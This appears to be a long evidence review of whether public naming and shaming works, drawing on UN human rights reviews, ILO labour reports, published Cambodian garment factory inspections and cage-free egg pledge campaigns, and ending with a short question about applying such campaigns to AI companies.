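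The UN's Universal Periodic Review allows a better test of public criticism. Since 2008, every UN member has been due for a review every few years. Other governments question its delegation in public for three and a half hours and make recommendations, about 150 per state on average in the first two rounds. The UN Human Rights Council drew lots in 2007 to set the order, so Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, could compare states under review with states waiting their turn, since the two groups differed mostly by chance.

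Between 2008 and 2020, governments granted amnesties to political opponents in 2.4 per cent of ordinary years and 4.4 per cent of review years. The chance that a state would begin prosecuting its own officials for abuses was 13.5 per cent in ordinary years and 18.2 per cent in review years. Only one truth commission, a body that investigates past abuses and may turn up new ones, began in a review year, compared with about seven expected at the usual rate. Levels of torture and political killings did not change in review years.

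Schmidt's explanation is that governments under observation take steps that look good and avoid those that might produce more evidence against them. This is close to the substitution Hafner-Burton described, but Schmidt's study is much better protected against selection bias. It also resembles the behaviour of the American manufacturers who may have switched to chemicals not on the published list. Israel's second review is an example of how governments time concessions. Israel skipped its scheduled date in January 2013, attended in October after months of pressure, and announced at the session that it was releasing a group of Palestinian prisoners that night. The release was also part of peace negotiations, so the review may have affected the timing more than the decision.

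The effects are modest. The higher amnesty rate amounts to roughly ten extra amnesties worldwide in 13 years, and none of the changes lasted beyond the year of the review. The review dates of another 56 states depended on their terms as council members, and the results for trials and truth commissions become less certain when Schmidt allows for this. More importantly, the lottery decided only when a state would face review, so this method would miss any constant restraining effect of knowing that a review is coming.

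### When other critics join in

Rights groups usually try to recruit others to help them shame a dictator, as in Keck and Sikkink's boomerang pattern. *Shaming and Blaming* (Murdie and Davis, 2012) tested whether this outside help is what makes shaming work. The study used a database that codes Reuters news reports by who did what to whom. One entry, for example, records that Human Rights Watch made a demand of the Macedonian government on 1 November 2001. The sample had about 1,300 observations, each covering one country in one year, from roughly 130 states between 1992 and 2004.

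OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* reports that criticism by international rights groups did not improve a government's record when nobody else took part. It did improve protection against abuses such as torture and killing where many rights groups worked inside the country, or where other governments, international organisations or prominent individuals also criticised the government. This outside pressure mattered more than the presence of rights groups inside the country and could work even where the country had none of its own, but the effect was strongest when both were present.

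This is good evidence for the weak form of the claim, but selection affects it too. Foreign governments may join a campaign when they see that a regime is ready to give way, and domestic groups flourish in countries that already tolerate them, so the combination could be a sign of an easy case as well as a cause of success. The data also end in 2004. Aryeh Neier, a founder of Human Rights Watch, wrote in 2018 that persuading Western governments to put pressure on others was "increasingly ineffective". In *Backlash against human rights shaming*, Snyder (2019) quotes this remark at the start of his case against the practice.

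Outside pressure can also involve coercion. *The impact of human rights INGO activities on economic sanctions* reports that the work of rights groups makes sanctions against repressive governments more likely. Murdie and Peksen (2014), in *The impact of human rights ingo shaming on humanitarian interventions*, found the same for military intervention, in a sample of non-Western countries from 1990 to 2005. A government named in an Amnesty report may therefore fear sanctions or intervention as well as embarrassment.

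*The path of the boomerang* separated the direct effect of campaigns by rights groups from their indirect effect through sanctions and military interventions. Campaigns improved conditions overall, but the sanctions and interventions they helped to bring about took away some of the gain. This suggests that shaming does not depend on the prospect of sanctions or troops. The finding is compatible with Murdie and Davis, because the outside pressure in their study was mostly further criticism. However, a threat of force that nobody carried out could still have helped, and sanctions tend to fall on countries where conditions are getting worse anyway.

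### Defiance

Snyder, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks shaming is often counterproductive. He uses the word only for emotional public denunciation that humiliates people over something central to their identity, not for a factual report on prison conditions. He argues that people's self-esteem depends partly on the standing of their nation or religion, so they may take an attack on their government's conduct as contempt for themselves. Leaders can then present the abuse as a tradition under foreign attack and win support by defending it. Uhuru Kenyatta won the Kenyan presidency while under indictment by the International Criminal Court, on a platform that condemned the court as imperialist. If movements and parties form around the grievance, the resistance may outlast the original dispute.

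Human Rights Watch says it criticises authorities and individual violators, not whole peoples. In March 2019, Snyder looked at its ten most recent reports and judged that six to eight shamed a government in his sense. In all ten, the abuse reflected attitudes widespread in the country, such as prejudice against disabled people or opposition to immigration. An ordinary citizen who shared those attitudes could easily feel accused.

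Public criticism of a government may harm local activists. In 2002 an Islamic court in Nigeria sentenced Amina Lawal to death by stoning for adultery, and campaigners around the world took up her case. openDemocracy's *Backlash* describes international ties as a liability for local activists on such cases, because they were trying to change practices that their neighbours regarded as religious. Schmidt mentions that US State Department officials wondered whether Equatorial Guinea's arrests of gay and transgender people in 2019 were a reaction to the country's UN review.

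According to the podcast *Why Shaming Other Countries Often Backfires, with Rochelle Terman*, the central dilemma of the political scientist's book *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) is that shaming is most common where it is least likely to work. Part of her evidence comes from the UN reviews, where she and Voeten found that governments go easy on their strategic partners. Yet a state under review is more likely to accept a criticism from a friendly state than a substantively identical one from another state. In other work, Terman found that rivals are especially likely to attack each other over issues that threaten a regime's legitimacy. Much of the criticism a government hears therefore comes from rivals it has good reason to dismiss, while the states with most influence over it tend to keep quiet.

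Terman and Voeten make no claim about whether governments carry out the recommendations they accept. But their result suggests that all the averages above may understate what a well-placed critic could achieve, because those averages describe the criticism governments receive, and much of that comes from badly placed critics.

The evidence for a general backlash is weak. Hafner-Burton's positive estimates for torture are small and open to the selection problem, and Schmidt, using the lottery, found no deterioration in any measure of abuse. Schmidt also cites survey experiments whose results don't fit the backlash theory. But a UN review is polite by Snyder's standards, so we can infer little about open humiliation from its harmlessness. Snyder thinks backlash depends on the circumstances, and is least likely when the shaming concerns specific conduct that the target can change, comes from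 inside the group, doesn't attack popular attitudes, and also puts pressure on the violator's associates.

Governments can also respond by staying away from the UN's Universal Periodic Review. Until 2020, only Israel had missed its scheduled review, and it attended nine months later. In 2025 the United States opted out of its own review, as CGLJ's *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025) describes. Lane (2026) argues in *Achieving universality* that refusals and withdrawals have already undermined the system's claim to cover every state. Each review starts from the recommendations that the state accepted at the previous one, so a state that does not attend leaves its critics with less to check next time.

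### Reports from an organisation that cannot coerce

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions agree on labour standards. Its reports are dry and legalistic, far from what Snyder means by shaming. They are also a cleaner test of publicity without coercion than most human rights work, because the ILO does not back them with a threat of enforcement. A World Trade Organization finding against a state, by contrast, gives other states a legal right to retaliate.

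Koliev and colleagues studied what this report calls correction, examining how states responded between 1989 and 2011 after the ILO reported them for violating its conventions. Respect for labour rights improved, most clearly where restrictions had been severe. Some of the improvement came almost immediately and lasted, and repeated reports over time also had an effect. The researchers checked whether the ILO had simply picked countries that were about to improve and found no sign that it had.

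Reports had more effect on states that were democratic, had more resources, and where labour organisations had a strong presence. States that depended heavily on the world economy reacted no more than others. This casts some doubt on the idea that governments respond because they fear losing trade or investment, and suggests that the pressure came from domestic voters and unions. The importance of resources fits Hafner-Burton's point about capacity. Active shaming by the ILO after a report made no further difference.

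Schmidt's results suggest the opposite about institutions, since several of the effects of UN reviews were concentrated in states whose courts do little to restrain the executive. The two studies may be measuring different kinds of response. A ruler who faces few constraints can free prisoners just before a review, but better treatment of workers requires inspectors, courts and unions that keep up the pressure after the report is published.

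Ma (2025), in *International Monitoring and Labor Rights*, compares two ILO committees to examine whether it matters who supplies the information. The first, a panel of 20 jurists, reviews the reports that governments normally write every three years on their own application of the fundamental conventions they have ratified. Unions have little say in this process, and a government can choose which unions to consult. The second hears complaints about violations of the right to organise. Unions and employers' associations can bring complaints against any member state, even one that has not ratified the conventions.

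Ma measured the results with an index of union rights that covers 1985 to 2012 and scores 37 possible violations, 21 in law and 16 in practice. During that period, 23 countries came under the first committee's scrutiny by ratifying both of the main conventions on union rights. Ma matched them with similar countries that had not done so and compared the changes in each group, a version of difference-in-differences. The ratifying countries' laws improved about as much as they would if a country stopped excluding industrial workers from unions, though the effect faded from the fourth year. Ma detected no change in how officials and employers behaved.

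The second committee's reports had a small effect on both law and practice. Each additional report preceded a gain of about 0.07 points in law and 0.11 in practice the following year. A general ban on unions counts for 10 points in the index, and requiring workers to get official permission to join one counts for 1. The average country faced around six complaints in the whole period, and Ma equates their combined effect on the law with abolishing that permission rule.

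Ma's explanation is that a committee can only press for what it can check. If it sees only a government's account of its own laws, the government can satisfy it by amending those laws. A union can report that a factory dismissed its organisers last month, and it has reason to be accurate because it wants the committee to believe its future reports. The timing of scrutiny does not seem to explain the difference, since the first committee also sent governments extra requests for information outside the usual schedule, and these had little additional effect.

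The comparison is still not quite fair. Ma measured exposure to the first committee by ratification, but a government that ratifies a convention may already have been planning to change its laws. The estimates for the second committee come from a different statistical model and a different set of countries. Countries with active unions also produce more complaints, although the results held when Ma excluded the countries with the best labour rights. The index also draws partly on ILO reports. Without the violations that only the ILO had recorded, the effect on practice shrank and became only marginally significant.

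A complaint can influence even a government that has promised nothing. China had ratified no convention on union rights when an international union federation complained about the killing and arrest of workers in the 1989 crackdown. A Labour Ministry official rejected some of the committee's requests in writing as "utterly unjustifiable", but privately kept asking ILO staff what to do about the case. To protect its reputation, China had by the time the case closed in 1992 supplied the names of more than 100 labour activists and the charges against them. Human Rights Watch and the union federation obtained the list, which made further pressure possible and, in Ma's account, was instrumental in the release of many of the activists.

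Ma's findings also qualify those of Koliev and colleagues, who did not distinguish law from practice. Some of the progress they found may have been only in law. Even a law that a government passed for show has some value, because local unions and courts can use it later.

Coercion also sometimes backs the ILO's standards. Menashe (2026), in *How International Labor Law Is Actually Enforced and Why It Matters*, finds that enforcement bodies outside the organisation increasingly rely on its standards and supervision. Cambodia, an early example, showed little interest in the two union conventions until its trade quotas came to depend on its labour record, and it ratified both in 1999. The American government set the quotas and used the ILO's findings when deciding how much more Cambodia could export. By the mid-2000s Cambodia had the most protective labour laws in its region, but Ma found no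 improvement in how workers were treated.

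## Cambodian garment factories with and without published inspections

Ma's finding concerned union rights across a whole country. In Cambodia, inspectors working for the ILO have checked hundreds of other conditions inside individual garment factories since 2001. Their programme published the names of factories that broke the rules until 2006 and again from 2014, and the inspections continued throughout. Of the historical cases, this comes closest to an experiment on publicity, although nobody chose factories at random and other things changed at about the same time.

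### Who inspected and what they published

The programme, now called Better Factories Cambodia, grew out of the 1999 trade agreement that let Cambodia earn larger American quotas by improving its labour record. Cambodia's own inspectors were not credible judges of that record, according to Polaski (2005) in *Combining Global and Local Forces*. The average civil servant earned $28 a month when the minimum wage in the garment factories was $45, and inspectors commonly took bribes from employers. (Polaski was the State Department's senior official on international labour until 2002, so she is not a neutral source on the scheme's success.) The two governments therefore turned to the ILO, which had never inspected workplaces before.

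Cambodian monitors arrived unannounced in teams of at least two, and the same team rarely assessed a factory twice. They checked about 405 points of national law and international standards, such as whether the emergency exits were unlocked and whether managers paid overtime correctly. At first, factories could choose whether to take part. Many had a reason not to, because the higher quota went to the country as a whole and a factory could benefit from it while leaving others to pay for the improvements. The Cambodian government then reserved the American quota for factories that let the monitors in.

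The first reports gave only totals for the industry. Monitors then went back to each factory, and a later report named those that had not fixed their violations. Managers therefore knew what the monitors had found and had time to fix it before outsiders could read about it. In the notation used earlier, p was close to 1 for any violation that the monitors found and the factory did not fix.

Ang and colleagues say the programme stopped naming factories in November 2006, but Better Work's case study, *Transparency in Cambodia's Garment Sector Working Conditions*, gives the year as 2005. Better Work, an international programme modelled on the Cambodian one, links the decision to the end of the quotas, the expiry of the trade agreement and a move towards training and advice. Factories and buyers still received individual reports, but the public saw only averages.

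By 2011 the programme had found that its monitoring was having less effect, and the next year it began working to resume publication. The 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which killed more than 1,100 people, sped this up. A new website, launched in March 2014, shows how each factory performs on 21 "critical issues" and separately lists the factories with the worst overall records. It also names unions whose strikes do not meet the legal requirements.

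| Period | Inspections | Factories named | American quota bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2004 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2005 to November 2006 | Yes | Yes | No |
| November 2006 to early 2014 | Yes | No | No |
| From March 2014 | Yes | Yes | No |

### After the naming stopped

Ang and colleagues analysed 1,154 inspections from 2001 to 2008. In their main estimate, factories were about 25 percentage points more likely to meet a requirement for the first time while the programme was naming them publicly. They studied first-time compliance because comparing overall compliance rates doesn't isolate the effect of naming. Factories met 83 per cent of requirements during the naming period and 89 per cent afterwards, but compliance had been rising for years and factories seldom undid an improvement, so the later figure includes gains from the earlier period.

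Most of the difference arose between a factory's first and second visits, when it could still avoid being named. This timing is good evidence that managers were reacting to the threat of publication. However, factories that joined later had less to fix, because they already met 88 per cent of requirements at their first inspection, compared with 83 per cent for those that joined while the naming policy was in force.

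The effect also depended on who bought the clothes. Ang and colleagues counted a buyer as sensitive to its reputation if it published reports or a website about its social responsibility and subscribed to the inspection reports. Factories with such a buyer had compliance rates about 4 points higher than the others. After naming ended, these factories kept improving, but more slowly. Compliance fell at factories without such a buyer, though it stayed above its starting level.

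This pattern fits the weak form of the claim. After publication stopped, a factory that supplied a careful brand still had an informed customer who could take its orders elsewhere. In a factory without such a customer, only the management knew the record. It is less clear why naming had ever worked on factories without such customers. Ang and colleagues argue that these factories had been benefiting from the good reputation of Cambodian clothing without contributing to it, and that naming them stopped this. That explains why other factories would want them named, but not what they stood to lose by being named. Perhaps some hoped to attract better customers.

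The researchers also did not directly observe why conditions didn't fall back to their old level. One possible reason is that some improvements, such as new equipment, cost a lot to introduce but little to keep. Ang and colleagues also suggest that the pressure made managers try better ways of treating workers, and that some found these raised productivity or quality. If so, publicity can prompt improvements that managers then keep out of self-interest.

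The study's main weakness is that publication stopped for every factory at the same time, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. A slowdown after 2006 could have had other causes, including the programme's own change of emphasis.

### After it returned

The second change allows a better comparison, because the new website published some results and not others. *Lights On* (Robertson 2020) uses difference-in-differences, the method Ma used on countries, to compare the change in compliance on published issues with the change on unpublished ones over the same period. If compliance on published issues rose from 90 to 92 per cent while compliance on unpublished issues fell from 84 to 83, the estimated effect would be 3 points, the 2 gained plus the 1 lost. Neither the higher starting point of the published issues nor a recession that lowered compliance at every factory would bias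 the estimate, provided that the two groups of issues would have moved in parallel without publication.

The published group consisted of the 21 critical issues, including child labour, forced labour, sexual harassment, freedom to join a union, unlocked exits, clean water and correct payment of the minimum wage. *Lights On* (Robertson, 2019), an earlier version of the study, estimated that compliance on these issues improved by 2.6 to 4.5 percentage points relative to other issues, depending on which ones it used for comparison.

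These modest gains came while average compliance was falling, from 93 per cent in 2011 to 89 per cent in 2017. Two of the weakest areas, emergency preparation and the treatment of bonuses, stopped declining and began to improve near the time of the change. Compliance on drinking water and machine guards kept falling until 2015. The estimated gain was largest when published issues were compared with issues on neither of the website's lists, and Robertson thinks factories may have moved resources from these unlisted issues to the published ones. If they did, the estimate exaggerates the benefit to workers, because a factory that gained 2 points on published issues but lost 2 on unpublished ones would show an effect of 4 points.

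The finding also depends on the method. *Firm Compliance and Public Disclosure in Vietnam* (Hollweg 2019) describes an unpublished 2017 analysis in which Robertson examined the same change with other techniques and got inconclusive results. One result suggested that factories were more likely to fall out of compliance after publication resumed.

The least compliant factories did not catch up. Robertson found that factories the website listed as low-compliance, which were two standard deviations below average, fell a further 3.6 points relative to other factories. Part of this could come from how the group was formed, since a bad inspection after 2014 could both put a factory on the list and count as evidence of its decline. Robertson attributes the decline to a lack of resources. Many of these factories were small, with around 400 workers, and resembled those that had already closed. Exposure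 may not improve a factory that cannot afford to comply.

Better Work itself reports more encouraging results. It says that a third of the first 51 factories due to appear on the website made improvements beforehand, and that the share holding regular evacuation drills rose from 55 to 73 per cent. One factory, after 13 assessments in more than ten years, fixed 38 of its 47 violations in 2013 because publication was coming. Another gave its long-serving casual workers regular contracts after it was put on the low-compliance list. But only four of the 13 factories on that list in the first two reports improved enough to leave it. The programme also chose which cases to describe, and had an interest in showing that its new website worked.

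### Vietnam, Jordan and a seven-country comparison

Better Work later introduced similar websites elsewhere. In Vietnam, it told factories in August 2015 that it would publish their results on 26 issues, and the website opened in 2017. Hollweg studied about 1,500 inspections and found that violations were roughly 4 percentage points less common after the announcement, after allowing for how long each factory had been in the programme. The policy applied to all the factories, so she had no comparison group.

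In Vietnam, factories improved by similar amounts on published and unpublished issues. Hollweg takes this as a sign that factories did not neglect the unpublished ones. Something unrelated to publication, such as better advice from the programme, could also explain it. Robertson's method relies on a gap between the two kinds of issue, so it would have found little or no effect in Vietnam.

Vietnamese factories, unlike Cambodian exporters, could respond to publicity by leaving the programme. Hollweg reports some evidence that more of them left after the announcement, but this is doubtful because the yearly dropout rate fell from 16 per cent in 2014 to 11–12 per cent in 2015 and 2016. It jumped only in 2017, when the data ended before many factories were due for their next visit. The factories that left in 2015 did have unusually bad records, though, and such departures raise the programme's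 average without improving anyone's working conditions.

*Working Conditions, Transparency, and Compliance in Global Value Chains* (Robertson 2019) found that in Jordan, compliance on 28 published issues improved by 4.6 points relative to unpublished ones. But compliance on the published questions about union rights fell relative to the unpublished ones. Employers may be more willing to fix a fire alarm than to give workers more power, much as governments give in most easily to criticism that threatens them least. Publication was not entirely voluntary, because the World Bank had made the website one of the conditions for releasing money to Jordan.

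The largest study is by Li, Kuruvilla and colleagues (2025), in *Public Disclosure of Supplier Labor Standards*. They used 5,330 assessments of 1,841 factories in seven countries from 2015 to early 2020, and compared five countries that adopted Better Work's website with Bangladesh and Cambodia. They sorted 153 standards into those published, unpublished ones on the same topics, and unpublished ones on other topics. Two versions of difference-in-differences gave these gains, in percentage points:

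| Standards | Standard method | Method designed for staggered start dates |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Unpublished, same topics | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Unpublished, other topics | 2.6 | 4.7 |

Li and colleagues call the gains in the last two rows spillovers. A manager who expects publication may improve compliance throughout the factory, for example by giving more authority to the staff who handle it. They point out that Robertson's method understates the benefit when this happens. If compliance rises by 4 points on published standards and by 3 on unpublished ones, the method measures an effect of only 1 point.

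Their comparison group was not free of publicity, because Cambodia already had its website. Haiti had published factory reports since 2010. When the researchers instead counted both countries as exposed throughout, the estimated gains were larger. Bangladesh never published Better Work's results, but a separate safety agreement there put inspections of individual factories online. Any improvement from that publicity would make the estimates too low. However, a new government policy in one of the five countries could have raised all three kinds of standard at once. This is less likely because the two groups of countries followed similar trends before the websites opened.

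Spillovers were weaker at factories with more press coverage. Each additional incident reported about a factory by news and other online sources was associated with a gain about 0.35 points larger on published standards, but about 0.42 points smaller on unpublished standards on other topics. Factories under scrutiny seem to have concentrated on the standards outsiders could see.

### Quotas, the state and the buyers

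The American quotas are the most obvious rival explanation for Cambodia's early progress. They gave the country bonuses of 9 per cent in each of the first three years, then 12 and 18 per cent, so factories had reason to press one another to comply. But the quotas ended in 2004, nearly two years before naming did. Ang and colleagues still estimated a large effect from naming when they looked only at inspections between June 2006 and May 2007, after the quotas had ended. The quotas also can't explain the gains after 2014. Polaski (2006) notes that the programme outlived the quotas partly because buyers valued it as "reputation insurance".

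The Cambodian state's influence is harder to rule out. Exporters had to admit the monitors, so the information was obtained through coercion even when violations went unpunished. The 2014 website was partly meant to strengthen government enforcement, and Better Work's director said that officials were concentrating on the most difficult cases. Yet the factories with the worst records did not improve relative to the rest. Other factories may have feared joining them on the list, but the law also covered most of the unpublished issues, so a general fear of officials would not explain why factories did better on the published ones.

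Buyers are the most plausible source of leverage. Polaski says buyers used the early reports to press for repairs and sometimes to move orders. Research by Chikako Oka, cited by Hollweg, found that compliance helped factories keep reputation-conscious buyers, although price, quality and delivery mattered more to where those buyers placed orders. Li and colleagues found that factories supplying more transparent brands improved no more than others after publication. But they measured how much a brand discloses, which may not predict whether it would drop a supplier. None of these studies tracks cancelled orders after a factory appears on a website, so the size of the loss managers feared remains unknown.

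In 2006 an American campaign group, the National Labor Committee, reported rape, beatings and withheld passports in Jordan's garment factories, and exports dropped sharply. Robertson attributes the fall to the report, though the end of the worldwide quota system had also increased competition by then. Jordan's government responded with more inspections, moved workers out of offending factories and brought criminal charges against managers. It then worked with the US government to set up Better Work Jordan.

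## Campaigns to make food companies keep cage-free egg pledges

Food companies that promise to stop using eggs from caged hens are mostly free to change their minds, whereas labour law bound the Cambodian factories whether or not anyone published their names. More than 2,700 companies had made this promise by mid-2025, usually with a deadline, according to Open Philanthropy's *Despite setbacks, battery cages are on the retreat* (2025). Open Philanthropy is a foundation that funds much of this campaigning, so it is not a neutral observer. Advocates of pressure on AI companies cite the egg campaigns as a model because they too want large companies to keep promises that have deadlines but no regulator to enforce them.

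A battery cage gives each hen less floor space than a sheet of paper. Cage-free hens can walk around and spread their wings, though many spend their whole lives in crowded barns.

Most of the pledges had no legal force when companies made them. A reader's comment beneath Open Philanthropy's article explains that a company in the United States can generally announce a plan and then drop it without penalty, because nobody gave it anything in return. A court might make an exception for someone who reasonably relied on a clear promise and suffered a definite injury, but it is hard to identify such a person when a supermarket keeps selling the same eggs.

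### How a campaign works

A campaign starts when staff at an advocacy group privately ask a company to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. If the company refuses or stalls, the group campaigns publicly against that company alone, with petitions, protests and bad publicity, until it publishes a pledge. Concentrating on one company makes the threat larger and gives the company something to gain by settling, since the campaign then moves on to another company. As part of the settlement, the group sometimes agrees to take its material off the web, which makes it hard for outsiders to count how many pledges followed a public campaign.

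Most of the largest American grocers and fast-food chains made their pledges in 2015 and 2016, and many set a 2025 deadline. Advocates then began to track progress. The main tracker is the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of 84 animal protection groups founded in 2016 by the Humane League, an American charity. It publishes a yearly count of fulfilled pledges and lists of offenders. The Humane League's *The Open Wing Alliance Releases Fair And Fowl 2025 Report* (2025) named the worst company in each of five sectors, including Radisson among hotels and Couche-Tard among retailers.

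Campaigners renew their pressure on companies that miss their deadlines. In January, Open Wing Alliance (2026) named nine restaurant companies that had not reported meeting their 2025 deadlines. The Humane League's *TELL CORPORATE EXECS* asks the public to write to executives at six brands, including Unilever and Aldi Süd, and demand that they reinstate their commitments and publish a timeline.

These campaigns depend heavily on what companies disclose. A shopper can read the label on a box of eggs, but can't tell where the egg in a biscuit came from. That may be why campaigners fault companies for not disclosing, whether or not they have kept their pledges.

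### Target's pledge

Campaigners wanted the American retailer Target to stop selling eggs from caged hens, and in 2016 it pledged to "transition to only cage-free shell eggs by 2025, pending available supply". The condition about supply left Target to judge whether enough was available. In its 2025 report, Target described the pledge as a goal and explained its failure to meet it by saying that cage-free eggs cost significantly more than conventional eggs, which it called its most affordable protein for families.

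Open Philanthropy found that a Target in Chicago charged $4.69 for its cheapest dozen cage-free eggs and $2.99 for its cheapest dozen from caged hens. The difference was $1.70, but cage-free eggs cost producers only 19 cents more per dozen. In Michigan, where the law bans the sale of eggs from caged hens, Target was selling cage-free eggs for $2.99.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what Target would lose by keeping its promise. Suppose a store sells 100 dozen eggs, 25 of them cage-free, and pays its suppliers 19 cents more for a cage-free dozen. If it sold only cage-free eggs and charged $2.99 for every dozen, it would pay about $14 more to replace the 75 dozen from caged hens. It would also take in about $43 less on the other 25 dozen, because it could no longer charge extra for them. Most of the loss would therefore come from giving up the profitable premium on cage-free eggs, although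 the store might recover some of it by charging more for organic eggs.

Michigan law bans the sale of eggs from caged hens, so Target's competitors there can't use them to undercut its prices. A Chicago store that kept its cage-free pledge while its rivals broke theirs could be undercut, so going cage-free costs a store less under the law than under a pledge.

Target responded by withdrawing its pledge, as many other companies did. Walmart and Kroger had backed away earlier. American advocates concentrated first on the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize, which had postponed its deadline by seven years, and on Subway, which had reported no progress for years. Campaigners have limited staff and can fight only a few companies at once, so when hundreds of deadlines fall in the same year, each company that misses one has less reason to expect a campaign.

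### How many companies kept their word

Campaigners most often quote a success rate of 92 per cent. According to Ethical Marketing News' *New Report* (2025), this rate covers 1,147 companies with public deadlines of 2024 or earlier. Roughly 1,055 of them had fulfilled their pledges by July 2025. The rate was 96 per cent in Europe, 86 per cent in Asia and 77 per cent in North America.

Companies that don't report their progress seem to count as failures, since the fulfilment rate is calculated over every company with a deadline in the period. It is less clear whether the rate still includes companies that cancel their pledges or move their deadlines. If they are excluded, withdrawals raise the rate.

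A bigger limitation is that the 92 per cent excludes every pledge due in 2025. According to the Open Wing Alliance, there were more than 1,000 of these, including over 100 from global companies. The older figure was still in use in May 2026, when The Humane League (2026) quoted it in a report naming caterers that had stopped reporting. Different denominators give very different impressions:

| What is counted | Result | Date |
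|---|---|---|
| Pledges due by the end of 2024 | 92% fulfilled | July 2025 |
| All pledges, including those not yet due | About 52% fulfilled (1,400 of 2,700) | Mid-2025 |
| Hens in the United States | About 48% cage-free | May 2026 |
| Hens in Europe | 62% cage-free | Mid-2025 |
| Hens in Britain | 82% cage-free | Mid-2025 |

After Betts (2025), who works on the count, announced the 92 per cent fulfilment rate, one reader pointed out that it measures companies rather than hens. If nine companies that each use the eggs of 10,000 hens keep their pledges, and one that uses the eggs of 910,000 hens breaks its pledge, the fulfilment rate is 90 per cent but only 9 per cent of the hens benefit. The same reader noted that the rate combines companies that finished on time with those that finished late. Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, writes that the vast majority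 of companies with 2024 deadlines met them on time. That may be true, but the 92 per cent figure isn't enough to show it.

A pledge can also be counted as "fulfilled" while the company still uses eggs from caged hens. In another release, the Open Wing Alliance (2026) celebrated the airport retailer Lagardère for reaching 100 per cent cage-free worldwide. In Asia, 62 per cent of this came from physical cage-free eggs and the rest from credits, which offset eggs from caged hens by paying for extra cage-free eggs elsewhere. Lagardère disclosed the split, and the credits may well help as many hens, but they are a looser standard than most customers would assume.

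The people who track the pledges also campaign for them, and they have reasons to err in both directions. A high fulfillment rate makes the remaining companies look like outliers, while a list of offenders gives supporters companies to write to. Their lists don't always agree with other accounts. In January 2026 the alliance said that Shake Shack and CKE Restaurants, which owns Carl's Jr., still bought eggs from caged hens. But Tasting Table's *Chick-Fil-A Is Breaking Its Promise To Only Use Cage-Free Eggs By 2026* lists Shake Shack and Carl's Jr. among the chains that had found plenty of cage-free eggs. Both may be partly right, since the alliance judges companies on their worldwide operations and on what they publish.

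The best independent check on the pledges is the number of cage-free hens. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimates the cage-free flock every month, partly from industry data. Agri-Pulse (2026) reports that, by USDA's figures, the flock reached a record 146.4 million hens in March 2026, 16 per cent more than a year earlier. The Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics* puts the cage-free share at about 48 per cent in May 2026, up from about 13 per cent a decade earlier.

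That is a very large change in how farmers keep animals, but it falls well short of what companies promised. Nearly all the big American grocers had pledged to sell only cage-free eggs by about 2025. If they had done so, the cage-free share would almost certainly be well over half.

### Companies that gave up

Among food manufacturers, Danone went fully cage-free in 2020, Hershey in 2022 and Campbell's in 2025, while Land O'Lakes, Flowers Foods and HP Hood removed their pledges, according to The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026). Other companies kept part of their pledges. *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a release from advocates in Bangkok carried by LiveNews.co.nz, examines ten international companies that had promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025. As of early November 2026, none had confirmed doing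 so in Asia.

The hotel group IHG reported that 99.2 per cent of its American hotels met its commitment, but none in Greater China did. Unilever had reached 100 per cent cage-free eggs in Europe and North America and 7 per cent in Asia and Oceania, and said it would end its worldwide commitment. Kraft Heinz limited its pledge to Europe and North America, and Sodexo set deadlines as late as 2035 for countries where cage-free farming is still developing.

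These companies may have kept their pledges where campaigners and customers were watching most closely. Cage-free eggs may also be much harder to buy in Asia. The figures fit both explanations, but the hotel group Marriott reported that 59 per cent of its egg spending at the hotels it manages in Greater China went on cage-free eggs, so supply cannot fully explain IHG's figure of zero.

### Laws, prices and bird flu

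Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* warns that a rise in pledges does not prove that campaigns caused it, because the law was changing too. The European Union has banned battery cages since 2012, though it still allows larger "enriched" ones. Poultry Times lists ten American states with cage-free laws, including California, Michigan and Massachusetts.

For companies that are behind on their national cage-free pledges, state laws seem to matter more than the pledges. Chick-fil-A promised in 2016 to go cage-free by 2026. It now says that bird flu and "numerous industry dynamics" make this uncertain, and it doesn't publish what percentage of its eggs are cage-free, though it says it follows state laws. Kroger sells only cage-free eggs in states that require it, and blames customers elsewhere for not buying enough of them. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*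 confirms that Kroger missed its 2025 deadline.

Laws can't explain why some companies went further than any state required. McDonald's, Starbucks, Costco and Amazon have all reached 100 per cent cage-free eggs across the United States. These companies are the best evidence that public promises work, though the laws may have helped by persuading farmers to build cage-free barns. Laws can also be delayed. In 2025, when many companies backtracked on their pledges, Arizona's governor delayed that state's ban by seven years and Nevada's governor delayed his state's by 120 days.

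Companies have used both low and high egg prices as excuses for not keeping their pledges. An economist at CoBank, an agricultural lender, said in Poultry Times' *Cage-free egg pledges yielding to market reality* that 229 companies had pledged just as egg prices collapsed after the bird flu outbreak of 2015. Cage-free eggs then had to compete with a glut of cheap conventional ones. Ten years later, companies blamed another outbreak and high prices. That explanation has weakened because a dozen eggs cost $2.25 on average in April 2026, 62 per cent less than a year before, according to The Poultry Site's *US egg prices fall sharply as flock rebuilds after HPAI losses* (2026).

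Bird flu also distorts the cage-free share of the flock. Tasting Table reports that about 75 per cent of the birds lost in recent years lived in cages, although only about 55 per cent of the flock did. Suppose a flock has 300 million hens, 165 million of them in cages. If 40 million die in those proportions, 135 million caged and 125 million cage-free hens remain, and the cage-free share rises from 45 to 48 per cent without any new cage-free barns. The number of cage-free hens has also grown, so bird flu can explain only some of the increase in their share, but part of the growth in 2026 came from farmers replacing birds they had lost.

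None of these figures compares companies that faced a campaign with similar companies that did not, whereas the better studies of garment factories made that kind of comparison for published standards. Campaigns probably obtained most of the pledges, since no law required companies to make them, but keeping the pledges probably depended much more on cost and the law.

### Should AI safety campaigners copy this?

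In 2023 a researcher who had studied several social movements argued that AI safety advocates should learn from the egg campaigns. The AI safety field had many policy experts and a few small protest groups, but it lacked organisations with permanent staff that kept up pressure on named companies. The Midas Project has since taken up this kind of work on AI companies. When the researcher wrote, 88 per cent of the companies whose egg deadlines had passed had gone cage-free, and a large group of deadlines was still to come in 2025.

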